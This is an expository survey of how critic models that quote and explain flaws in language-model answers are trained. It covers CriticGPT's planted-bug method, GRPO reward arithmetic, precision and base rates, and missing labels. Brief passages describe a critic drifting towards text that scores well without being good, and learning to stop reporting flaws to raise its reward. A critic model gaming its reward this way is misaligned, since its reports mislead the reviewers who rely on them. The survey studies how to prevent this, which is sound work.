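# Training signals for models that annotate specific flaws in language-model responses

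## What a flaw-annotating model does and how it is trained

A flaw-annotating model is a language model that reads a question and another model's answer, quotes the passages of the answer that are wrong, and explains what is wrong with each. Researchers usually call such a model a critic. (It is unrelated to the critic in reinforcement learning, which is a value network that predicts future reward.) Developers use critics to point human reviewers to mistakes they would otherwise miss, and to supply the reward when training the models that write the answers. Both uses depend on the critic being right about particular passages. But training a critic requires a single number for each critique, and researchers disagree about what that number should measure.

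### The task

The critic takes a question and an answer and outputs a critique, which is a list of annotations. Each annotation covers one flaw and contains a span (a quoted stretch of the answer), an explanation, and sometimes a severity rating. If the answer has no flaws, the list should be empty.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give an example from CriticGPT, a critic they trained at OpenAI. The question asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses anything outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer converts the requested path to an absolute path and then tests it with this line:

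```python
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):
```

CriticGPT's comment flags the check as insecure because users "could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly." It recommends the function `os.path.commonpath` or something more robust.

The comment is correct. `startswith` compares characters, not whole directory names, so a file in `/safedir_old` passes the test because its path also begins with `/safedir`. A symlink is a file that redirects to another place on the disk, and one inside `/safedir` can lead out of it unnoticed. The recommended function compares whole directory names, which fixes the first problem, but it fixes the second only if the programmer also resolves the links. Even a good annotation can therefore find the right line and describe the fault accurately but offer only a partial fix, and a grader has to decide how much credit to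 give it.

The same answer raises an exception called `FileAccessError`, which Python does not define. If the rest of the program does not define it either, a second annotation should report the undefined exception, probably with a lower severity. A complaint about the length of the variable names would be a nitpick, which is true but too minor to be useful. A false alarm is a complaint about a flaw that does not exist.

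For training, a program has to be able to compare spans, so they need exact positions. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) represents each span by its start and end character positions, and the correct output for a clean answer is the empty set. Its critic looks for hallucinations, defined as statements that the source document contradicts or does not support. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model quotes the offending text and an ordinary search finds its position, so the model doesn't need to count characters. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) uses a similar format, a list of quoted spans that the model leaves empty if it finds nothing. All three works grade only the location of an error. A full critic also has to explain the error, and explanations are much harder to grade by program.

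### Why a score is not enough

A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and it usually outputs a single number. It might give the file function above a low score. The programmer would then know that something was wrong, but not that the problem was in one line.

A score, a right-or-wrong label and a choice between two answers are all verdicts, overall judgments that leave out the reasons. Verdicts about the final answer can also miss errors. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined responses in which a model misquoted or skipped values from a table. On one standard set of table questions, the open model Qwen3-8B still reached the correct final answer in 47% of the responses that contained such an error, and a grader that checked only final answers would have passed all of those. The figure is approximate because another language model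 did the counting, and it was right in about 93% of the cases that the researchers inspected by hand.

Some critics give both a score and a reason. Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023), in *Digital Socrates*, trained a model to examine the reasoning behind answers to multiple-choice questions. It names the most significant flaw, or "None", assigns it to one of eight categories, suggests a correction and rates the reasoning from 0 to 5. GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B had similar accuracy on science questions, but the categories showed that Llama2-70B's wrong answers more often rested on false facts. The model annotates only the main flaw, even when the reasoning has several.

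### How developers train a critic

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect finished critiques and train an existing language model to reproduce them, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). If *x* is the input and the example critique has *T* tokens *c*₁ to *c*ₜ, training minimises the loss

L = −(1/T) · Σ log P(cₜ | c₁ … cₜ₋₁, x)

where the sum runs over all the tokens of the critique. The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to each next token of the example. The method remains in use: *CriticGEC* (2026), which presents a critic for corrections of Chinese grammar, trains it with this loss.

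Fine-tuning has two drawbacks. First, people or a stronger model must supply the critiques. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *Critique-RL* that such supervision is expensive and that the data often looks quite different from what the model in training would produce. Second, the loss counts every token equally, so matching the example's wording counts as much as naming the right line of code.

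Learning from human preferences takes advantage of the fact that people usually find it easier to judge a critique than to write one. In the procedure of McAleese and colleagues, the critic writes several critiques of the same answer, contractors rate them, and a reward model learns to predict the ratings. The researchers then use proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the critic to write critiques with higher predicted ratings. The critic learns from its own attempts and can arrive at critiques that no person would have written. But the reward model only approximates human judgment, so the critic can drift towards text that scores well without being good. The usual precaution is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

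PPO also needs a value network, typically about as large as the model in training, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without it. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same input, scores each one, and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of output *i* is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / standard deviation(R)

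where *R*ᵢ is that output's reward and *R* stands for the rewards of the whole group. Suppose a critic writes four critiques of one answer and they earn 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first critique more probable and the last one less probable. The two average critiques have no effect. Had all four earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the critic would have learned nothing from that answer, a frequent problem when answers contain few flaws.

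GRPO works with any source of reward. *R* can come from a reward model or from a fixed rule that compares the critique with stored labels. Choosing GRPO therefore doesn't settle what *R* should measure, which is the harder choice.

### Precision, recall and F1

Many of the candidate rewards, and most evaluations, rest on three simple measures. Take an answer with four real flaws and a critic that reports three. Two of its reports are real and the third is a false alarm. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, here 2/3. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports, here 2/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

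F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a critic cannot earn a high F1 by reporting almost everything or almost nothing. But critics that make very different errors can still have the same F1. For example, a second critic might report ten flaws in the same answer, including all four real ones. Its precision is 0.4 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is again 4/7, even though the first critic missed two flaws and this one missed none but left its reader with six false alarms to check.

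On RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people marked the unsupported passages, Dong and colleagues report that GPT-5, which had no special training for the task, had a recall of 71% but a precision of only 31%. Their own 4-billion-parameter critic had a lower recall of 60% but a precision of 67%. GPT-5's F1 score was 43 out of 100, and the critic's was 63. These figures are based on characters of text rather than flaws, so a long span weighs more than a short one. When an answer has no flaws and the critic reports none, the reward is set to 1, because the formula would otherwise divide zero by zero.

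### How the work began

The research goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, OpenAI, 2022). The base task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. People wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and the researchers fine-tuned language models on these critiques. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the story is set in a video game. Unlike current annotations, the critique is a free comment with no quoted span.

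The same models also learned two yes-or-no tasks. In the first, which the researchers called critiqueability, the model judges whether an answer contains any flaw. In the second, helpfulness, it judges whether a given critique is valid and useful. The model had to produce a critique whenever asked, even of a perfect answer, so only the critiqueability score could indicate that there was nothing to criticise.

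Reviewers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. When a summary's writer had deliberately hidden a flaw in it, reviewers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

The paper's most lasting contribution is probably its comparison of three abilities: generating a good answer, recognising a flawed one, and describing the flaw. To measure them on one scale, the researchers had the model write two answers and then chose between them in different ways. In one, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In another, they had the model criticise both answers, asked people how severe the criticisms were, and kept the answer with the less severe criticism. If the first method picks better answers than the second, the model can detect flaws that its critiques fail to convey.

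For summaries, the first method picked better answers, and the gap was about as wide for large models as for small ones. The gap also appeared in a logic puzzle, but it was reversed in an addition task and a reading-comprehension task. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques." They also pointed out a weakness in the evidence: a model might recognise a particular writer's style and guess that this writer's summaries tend to be poor, without having noticed any flaw. Some of the gap may be due to such guesses, which no amount of training in critique-writing would turn into valid explanations.

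More recently, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found something similar using a different method in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the working that models write out before they answer. On grade-school problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 left the error uncorrected in the working but still gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 43%. However, a correct final answer is only indirect evidence that a model noticed the error, and the effect nearly vanished for errors the models had made themselves. The smallest R1 model made errors in its working on 17.5% of the unaltered problems and still reached the correct answer in only about one in nine of those. Unspoken recognition of inserted errors may not extend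 to natural flaws, which are the ones a critic has to find in use.

The 2022 models learned by supervised fine-tuning alone, which the researchers listed as a limitation. Most later projects use fine-tuning as a warm-up before reinforcement learning, but the benefit of adding reinforcement learning is less clear than this trend suggests. Su and colleagues raised the average F1 of a 7-billion-parameter model from 50.1 with fine-tuning to 55.9 with reinforcement learning. But the fine-tuned model answered immediately while the other reasoned first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues started from a model that already reasoned, and plain GRPO scored 60.2 against 58.7 for fine-tuning. This modest gain suggests that the choice of reward matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

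### Five candidate signals

Researchers have implemented five proposals for that reward in working systems. McAleese and colleagues have people plant flaws in answers and rank critiques of the altered answers, then train a reward model on the rankings. Su and colleagues reward the critic according to how much the text it marks overlaps with the text people marked. Xi and colleagues give the critique to the model that wrote the answer and reward the critic when the revised answer is correct. They also reward the critic for judging the original answer correctly. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, add a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the flaws reported in a mathematical proof are real and justify the critic's score. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, train a generative reward model, which writes out its reasons before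 its verdict, and reward it for a correct verdict only to the extent that its reasons match those of human experts.

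## Why responses with few flaws give little to learn from

A critic learns to find flaws from flawed answers, but good language models write many answers without flaws. Researchers often call this sparse supervision, a term that covers four problems. First, flawed examples are scarce. Second, when flaws are rare, even a fairly accurate critic raises mostly false alarms. Third, annotators overlook flaws, so training can penalise a critic for finding them. Fourth, reinforcement learning gets no learning signal when every attempt earns the same reward. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

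### Few flawed examples

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, gave six language models the same 2,965 tasks: answering questions from retrieved passages, summarising news, and describing local businesses from structured data. Two annotators independently marked the hallucinations in each response. They found at least one in 7,664 of the 17,790 responses, which leaves 57% without a marked flaw. The models differed greatly:

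| Model | Responses with a marked flaw | Share of 2,965 | Marked spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 401 | 14% | 533 |
| GPT-4 | 406 | 14% | 485 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1,395 | 47% | 2,608 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,677 | 57% | 3,799 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,832 | 62% | 3,302 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,953 | 66% | 3,562 |

Because all six models had the same tasks, this is good evidence that better models leave fewer flaws. The two OpenAI models wrote a third of the responses but account for only 7% of the marked spans, so a critic trained on the whole collection learns mostly from the mistakes of weaker models, even if its developers want it to check stronger ones. The task also matters, since GPT-4 had a marked flaw in 28% of its business descriptions but in only about 5% of its answers to questions.

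Flawed responses often contain just one flaw. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of 4,000 Arabic responses, 55% had no marked error, and only 22% of the flawed ones had more than one. Some errors were also very small, with 8% of the marked spans covering a single word.

Translation offers a longer record, since the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people mark errors in the output of competing systems. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, found that between 19% and 63% of translations in the 2022 and 2023 data had no marked error, depending on the languages and the type of text. Short chat messages were at the top of that range. For English to German, the share fell from 52% in 2022 to 25% in 2023, but the 2023 translations were whole paragraphs, which leave more room for error, so the drop doesn't show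 that the systems got worse.

The share of flawless texts varies widely even among human translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) counted marked errors in the human reference translations that WMT uses for comparison, and found them in 19% to 87% of segments. That share therefore depends heavily on the language, the material and the annotators, as well as on who wrote the text.

The share of flawless responses also depends on how hard the task is, which organisers can change. For WMT's 2025 evaluation, a program selected source texts predicted to be difficult for translation systems (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). So better models raise the share of flawless responses on a fixed set of tasks, but the share may not rise from one year's test to the next.

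### Base rates

When flaws are rare, even a well-trained critic can report more false alarms than real flaws. For example, a critic might review 1,000 responses, of which 100 contain one flaw each. If it finds 80 of those flaws and raises one false alarm on 10% of the 900 clean responses, it makes 170 reports, of which 90 are false. Its precision is 47%.

Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 responses are flawed. The same critic finds 8 flaws and raises 99 false alarms on the 990 clean responses. Its precision falls to 8/107, or about 7%. The critic is no worse than before. Only the base rate, the share of responses that contain a flaw, has changed. In general,

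precision = *b* · *r* / (*b* · *r* + (1 − *b*) · *f*)

where *b* is the base rate, *r* is the critic's recall and *f* is the share of clean responses on which it raises a false alarm. To return to 47% precision at the lower base rate, the critic would have to cut *f* from 10% to about 0.9%.

The effect is large even within one dataset. If this imaginary critic reviewed GPT-4's answers to the RAGTruth questions, its precision would be about 29%. On Mistral-7B's business descriptions, 93% of which have a marked flaw, its precision would be 99%. Precision is therefore of little use for judging a critic without the base rate.

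The calculation assumes that the critic finds the flaws of strong and weak models equally well, which is probably too generous. Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, tested programs that score translations without a reference translation. They measured the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen flawed segment as worse than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Unlike precision, this measure doesn't depend on the base rate. On Chinese-to-English translations, CometKiwi reached 0.79 on the output of a low-ranked translation system but only 0.66 on the top-ranked system's. Rarity can't explain the drop, because annotators had marked an error in 799 of the top system's 1,177 segments. The comparison covers only three translation systems for each of two language pairs, and Garland and Berger say only that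 the scores "seem to decrease". If the pattern holds, the flaws of better models are both rarer and harder to spot.

Low precision affects training as well as use. Suppose a developer rewards the critic with +1 for each real flaw it reports and −1 for each false alarm. The average report earns about −0.06 at 47% precision and about −0.85 at 7%. Unless the critic can tell its better reports from its worse ones, the quickest way for it to increase its reward is to stop reporting.

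### Missing labels

Training data usually doesn't distinguish a sound passage from one with a flaw that nobody noticed, because both are unmarked. In the span-based reward described earlier, an empty critique of a response labelled clean scores 1, and a critique that reports anything scores 0. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, criticise the underlying F1 measure for this "all-or-nothing" behaviour, since the score is 0 however minor the reported error is.

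The consequences are worse when the label is wrong. Suppose the annotators missed the only flaw in a response, and one of eight sampled critiques reports it while the other seven report nothing. The correct critique earns 0 and the others earn 1. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so GRPO gives the correct critique an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, which makes the only correct critique much less probable after training.

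A gentler score would not fix this. Lyu and colleagues propose a softer version of F1 that gives nearly full marks to a critic that flags only a little in a clean text. They were evaluating critics and choosing among their outputs, not training them with GRPO. Under GRPO, if the rewards in the example were 0.95 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, dividing by the standard deviation would give exactly the same advantages.

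The gaps can be large, as in RAGTruth. According to Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, a re-annotation of 408 RAGTruth responses raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then rechecked the whole test set. They used a language model to flag the 1,546 responses where its judgment differed from the original label, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. They found 1.68 times as many flawed cases as the original annotators had.

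Oversight by the earlier annotators probably doesn't explain all of the tenfold increase in spans. The later annotators may also have applied a stricter standard or divided the same text into smaller pieces. On the other hand, the recheck of the test set included only a sample of 70 responses from those on which the language model and the original label agreed, so it would have missed most flaws that both had overlooked.

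The new labels also change a detector's scores. For two versions of LettuceDetect, an existing detector, Dong and colleagues list 77% to 80% precision and 76% to 78% recall on the original labels at deciding whether a response contains any flaw. On the revised labels, Yu and colleagues report 91% precision and 55% recall. It seems that many of the detector's apparent false alarms were real flaws, and that it missed far more flaws than the old labels showed.

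Careful annotation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The original RAGTruth annotators agreed on 92% of responses, but two people can overlook the same flaw. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), individual annotators were about 77% accurate after two rounds of training, and 89% accurate where two of them agreed. How the text is presented also matters. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), annotators compared two translations side by side. A review of 50 segments found that many of the accuracy errors they marked had gone unmarked in ordinary annotation.

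Annotators disagree even more about exact spans. For 14 language pairs in the WMT 2025 data, Lavie and colleagues scored a second annotator's marks against the first's, as they would a critic's. F1 averaged 47 out of 100 and ranged from 12 for English-to-Japanese to 93 for English-to-Maasai, where annotators often marked the whole segment as wrong. A critic that perfectly reproduced the second annotator's marks on the Japanese translations would therefore score 12.

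Labels can be missing even when flaws are plentiful. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in long responses. The annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response, but their agreement on exact spans was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the annotators weren't asked to mark everything and might well have endorsed each other's marks. If so, the lack of a mark is very weak evidence that a passage is good.

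### Groups without contrast

The last problem comes from the training algorithm and would remain even if every label were correct. GRPO provides no training signal when all the critiques in a group receive the same reward. Suppose a critic has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw on each try, and the reward is 1 for finding it and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight critiques, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and the critic learns nothing from those groups.

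Easy clean responses have the opposite problem. If the critic correctly reports nothing 95% of the time, about 66% of groups contain only correct critiques, and these have no effect either. For a chance of success *p* and a group of *G* samples, the share of groups without contrast is *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ:

| Chance of success per sample | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
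| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The critic learns most readily from cases that it gets right about half the time. For flaws that it rarely finds, the table probably understates how often all eight attempts in a group fail. If 5% is an average over many responses, some flaws will be easier to find and others nearly impossible. For example, if the critic finds half of the flaws 10% of the time and never finds the rest, all eight attempts fail in about 72% of groups.

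Larger groups help, but they can also waste more samples. Su and colleagues used 16 samples per response. Dong and colleagues observe that small groups can earn zero reward on a hard example every time it comes up, but object that larger groups produce many "zero-advantage" groups on easy examples. As the table shows, a larger group is actually less likely to lack contrast, but it wastes more samples when it does. With a 99% chance of success, a group of 8 wastes about 7 samples on average, and a group of 64 wastes about 34.

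A reward with partial credit produces fewer ties, because a critique that marks part of the right passage scores higher than one that misses it. However, on a flawed response, a critique that reports nothing and one that reports an imaginary flaw both have an F1 of 0, so GRPO does not favor either one, even though they are very different failures. Some differences in reward are also uninformative. If seven critiques get 0 and the eighth gets 0.1 because it happens to mark a few of the right words, the eighth receives an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had scored 1.

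### Why more data of the same kind is not enough

Having people annotate more ordinary answers produces more flawed examples, but slowly. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which used a slightly reduced set of the RAGTruth questions, reports flaws in 4.4% of GPT-4's answers and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. At those rates, a developer who wants 1,000 flawed answers has to annotate about 23,000 from GPT-4. About 2,000 from Llama-2-7B would be enough, but that model is less like the ones a critic will have to check.

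Developers can also give flawed examples more weight. Su and colleagues did this to balance their training data, but they needed only a small correction because the data contained 5,534 flawed and 6,725 clean responses. If only 5% of responses were flawed, each flawed one would have to count 19 times as much as a clean one, and the critic would train repeatedly on the same few flaws. It would also learn a base rate of one flawed response in two. Suppose it gives a response a 90% probability of being flawed, which would be accurate for balanced data. Where only 5% of responses are flawed, the true probability is about 32%. Balancing the training data therefore doesn't solve the base-rate problem and can increase false alarms.

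Collecting more data doesn't fix missing labels either. If annotators tend to overlook a certain kind of flaw, a critic trained on a larger dataset will more reliably learn to ignore it. Adding annotators per response would help more than adding responses, but it also makes each flawed example more expensive.

More data yields more groups with contrast, since some responses will be neither too easy nor too hard, but the share of groups without contrast stays the same. That share may grow as training proceeds, because once the critic has mastered the moderately difficult cases, only the flaws it almost never finds and the clean responses it almost always gets right remain.

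### Which problems the five signals address

- **Planted flaws:** McAleese and colleagues make flawed examples by hand, so every altered answer has at least one flaw whose place and nature they know, and they found that raters agreed less about critiques of unmodified code.
- **Span overlap:** Su and colleagues create contrast within groups by giving partial credit, and they reduce the influence of clean responses to counter the reward's bias towards reporting nothing.
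- **Better answers:** Xi and colleagues avoid the need for marked passages by checking whether the revised answer is correct, so an annotator's oversight can't count against the critic.
- **Checking each reported flaw:** Shao and colleagues address missing labels and false alarms together, since their meta-verifier can accept a real flaw that nobody marked and reject an imaginary one.
- **Comparison with human reasons:** Wang and colleagues create contrast between critiques that reach the same verdict for different reasons, while Dong and colleagues seek it in groups that would otherwise fail by having a teacher model guide the critic's revisions.

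## Planting known flaws and asking people to rank the critiques

When flawed answers are scarce, the most direct remedy is to make some. A person inserts an error into an ordinary answer and writes a description of the error. People who later compare critiques of that answer can check each critique against the description.

Critiques are hard to rate without a known flaw to check them against. Suppose a critic warns that a function will corrupt data if two programs call it at once. A rater who doesn't know the library can't easily tell whether this is true, and may not notice that the critic overlooked something worse. Style also influences raters, so a confident, well-phrased critique can rank first even if it identifies nothing important. McAleese and colleagues planted flaws when they trained CriticGPT partly for these reasons, and partly because too few ordinary answers had severe flaws.

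A known flaw should make the ratings more consistent, which should make the reward model more accurate and the critic better. But this helps in practice only if a critic that learns to find planted flaws also finds natural ones.

### How CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT on GPT-4, so its scores say little about current models. The questions that its design raises are still open.

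The researchers started with coding questions from ChatGPT's training data and ChatGPT's answers to them. Contractors then added subtle bugs to the answers. In one illustration, ChatGPT's code creates a list of *n* separate empty lists, and the contractor changes it to repeat one empty list *n* times. Both versions print the same result, but in the altered one, adding an item to any of the lists adds it to all of them. The contractor describes the bug as if reviewing a colleague's code, writing, "This creates multiple references to the same list."

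Next, the contractor runs an existing critic on the altered answer three times. If the critic finds the bug every time, the contractor is supposed to plant one that is harder to find. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also replaced the critic twice during the project, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to fool ChatGPT and many to fool an early CriticGPT.

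The rule is a mild filter. A bug that the critic finds 80% of the time still has a 49% chance of passing, since 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49. The rule also sets no upper limit on difficulty, so a bug that the critic never finds always passes.

The same contractor then compares four critiques of the altered answer. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rates each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions:

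- Does it report the planted bug?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain a nitpick?
- Does it contain a false alarm?
- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, compared with the other critiques?

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) points out that the person who planted a bug can easily tell which critiques caught it. But contractors rated their own critiques more generously than independent raters did.

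The reward-model and PPO steps described earlier use only the overall ranking, so the planted bug affects the reward only through the contractor's overall opinion. A contractor may still prefer a critique that missed it. This helps when an answer has other flaws. In the same illustration, a second function should reverse a list but instead returns everything except the last item. A critique that reported this unplanted bug would get no credit on the first question but could still rank well overall.

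The training data also included unaltered answers. McAleese and colleagues describe the altered ones as the large majority, but their token counts imply a more even mix of about 7,300 altered and 5,700 unaltered answers.

### Searching for a better critique

After training, McAleese and colleagues improved the critiques further with a search, which they call Force Sampling Beam Search. It works as follows:

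1. The program forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage of the answer, and samples four ways to continue.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end marker from each of the two, forces the critic to quote another passage, and samples four continuations of each.
4. It repeats this until it has completed four rounds.

The first round yields 4 critiques and the other three yield 8 each, which makes 28. From these, the program chooses the critique with the highest value of

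reward-model score + λ · number of highlights

where a highlight is one annotation and λ is a length bonus that the user sets. For example, one critique might have 2 highlights and a score of 1.5, and another 5 highlights and a score of 0.9. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.4, so the short critique wins. With λ = 0.3, they are 2.1 and 2.4, and the long one wins.

Changing λ varied CriticGPT's average number of highlights from two to five, and the standard version produced about four. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false alarms and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help reviewers most.

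The search forces the critic to quote something at the start, so it can't return an empty critique, even when the answer has no flaws. It also relies on the reward model to tell useful extra comments from useless ones, so any bias in the reward model affects both training and search. The same search and reward model made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they were still less precise than CriticGPT's, so the critic's own training also mattered.

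### What CriticGPT achieved

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of these bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors who reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers' shorter reviews, then to their unfamiliarity with particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The choice of bugs should, if anything, have favoured the human reviewers, because contractors had tried to keep bugs that a model sometimes missed.

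The results on natural bugs are more important, and the margins there were smaller:

| Comparison on natural bugs | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT and a person | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT and a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The widely quoted figure of 63% can refer to either of two comparisons. McAleese and colleagues use it in their abstract to compare CriticGPT with people, while OpenAI uses it in the announcement to compare CriticGPT with ChatGPT. The published intervals have a confidence level of only 69%. A 95% interval for the comparison with people would run from roughly 58% to 67%, so the preference for CriticGPT is clear but moderate.

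These natural bugs came from answers that an earlier rater had scored low, with a description of a clear problem. Because a person had already noticed every one of them, the sample leaves out the flaws that people overlook, which are the ones they most need a critic to find. As one would expect, reviewers found the natural bugs easier to catch than the planted ones, and the natural bugs were less severe.

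In the most direct test of planting, McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on critiques of unaltered code. These critics "severely under-performed" on both planted and natural bugs. However, GPT-4 judged this comparison, based on the questions that people had answered in other comparisons, and the researchers published no figures. Removing the altered answers may also have left these critics with less training data. The result supports planting, but less strongly than the human comparisons do.

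McAleese and colleagues suspect that the cause was disagreement among raters. Two contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was an ordinary low-rated answer, but they agreed more when the code had a planted bug with a description. Agreement was also higher for natural bugs when the raters saw an earlier rater's description. Some of the benefit of planting bugs may therefore come from having a description, which planting reliably provides.

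CriticGPT also found problems outside the domain of its training. The researchers ran it on a large set of mostly non-code ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they said it had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

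The difference could be because CriticGPT picked out the worse answers, because its critiques showed people real flaws they would have missed, or because the critiques persuaded people of flaws that weren't there. The design can't separate these explanations. The 24% also applies only to answers on which CriticGPT reported a problem, so it isn't the share of all "flawless" answers with a serious flaw. In the other 76%, the critique did not substantially lower the rating. The result is still good evidence that some of what a critic learns from planted bugs in code carries over to other kinds of text.

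In a harder task, critiques did not significantly help contractors choose between two solutions to a competition programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had critiques of both solutions and 20 minutes to decide, but could not run any code. The failed solutions contained natural bugs, and the researchers needed many samples from ChatGPT to find suitable pairs, while the critic got only one attempt at each solution. The critic was an early version without the search, so the later version might have done better.

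### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that planted bugs are "quite different" from the errors models make on their own. Because of this difference, CriticGPT had learned, before the search was added, to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs. But ChatGPT had much more training. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, so the skill it learned from planted bugs did transfer.

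Editing might also leave traces that a critic could learn to recognise instead of the bug itself. To check, the researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, which rules out the most obvious traces. Larger models did better, but they could have been detecting either the traces or the bugs.

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, compared bugs of different origins directly. They kept the programming tasks and tests the same and changed only the source of the faulty code. For one set, people made one to four small edits to a correct solution. For others, models tried to solve the task and failed. In between was a set in which people edited a model's failed attempt. The researchers then asked strong models to fix the code, with these success rates:

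| Source of the bug | GPT-5.2 | o4-mini | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person edited a correct solution | 67.7% | 66.1% | 76.4% |
| A person edited a model's failed attempt | 36.2% | 37.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's own error | 19.7% | 18.9% | 15.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b's own error | 17.3% | 15.0% | 13.4% |

The models repaired planted bugs more than three times as often as natural ones. The gap narrowed when they also saw the output of the failed tests, but GPT-5.2 still fixed 67.7% of the planted bugs and only 44.9% and 50.4% of the natural ones. Planted bugs are probably easier to fix because everything around them is correct, so the fixer only has to undo a small change. A model's own error may affect the whole solution. In one task, for example, both models summed the array along the wrong axis, so the later steps used the wrong numbers.

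Fixing a bug is a different task from annotating it, since a critic might describe an error that it could not repair. The people in this experiment also didn't have to choose bugs that a model missed, so their bugs were probably easier than CriticGPT's. Still, the comparison suggests that success on planted flaws can greatly overstate success on natural ones.

Even planted errors that closely match natural ones may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to do four-digit multiplication and 4×4 sudoku in written steps. In a fifth of the training examples, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by a fixed sentence flagging the mistake and then by the correct step. They then tested the models by cutting off worked solutions right after the first error and checking whether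 the model's next step flagged it.

Qwen2.5 detected 94% of planted errors in sudoku but only 8% of the errors that a related model made on its own. For gemma-3 on multiplication, the rate fell from 83% to 20%. The smallest drop was Qwen2.5's on multiplication, from 100% to 78%. The planted errors were not obviously unrealistic. Wu, Kapur and colleagues generated 10,000 planted errors at each point where a model had gone wrong in multiplication, and in 95% to 99% of cases at least one was identical to the model's own error.

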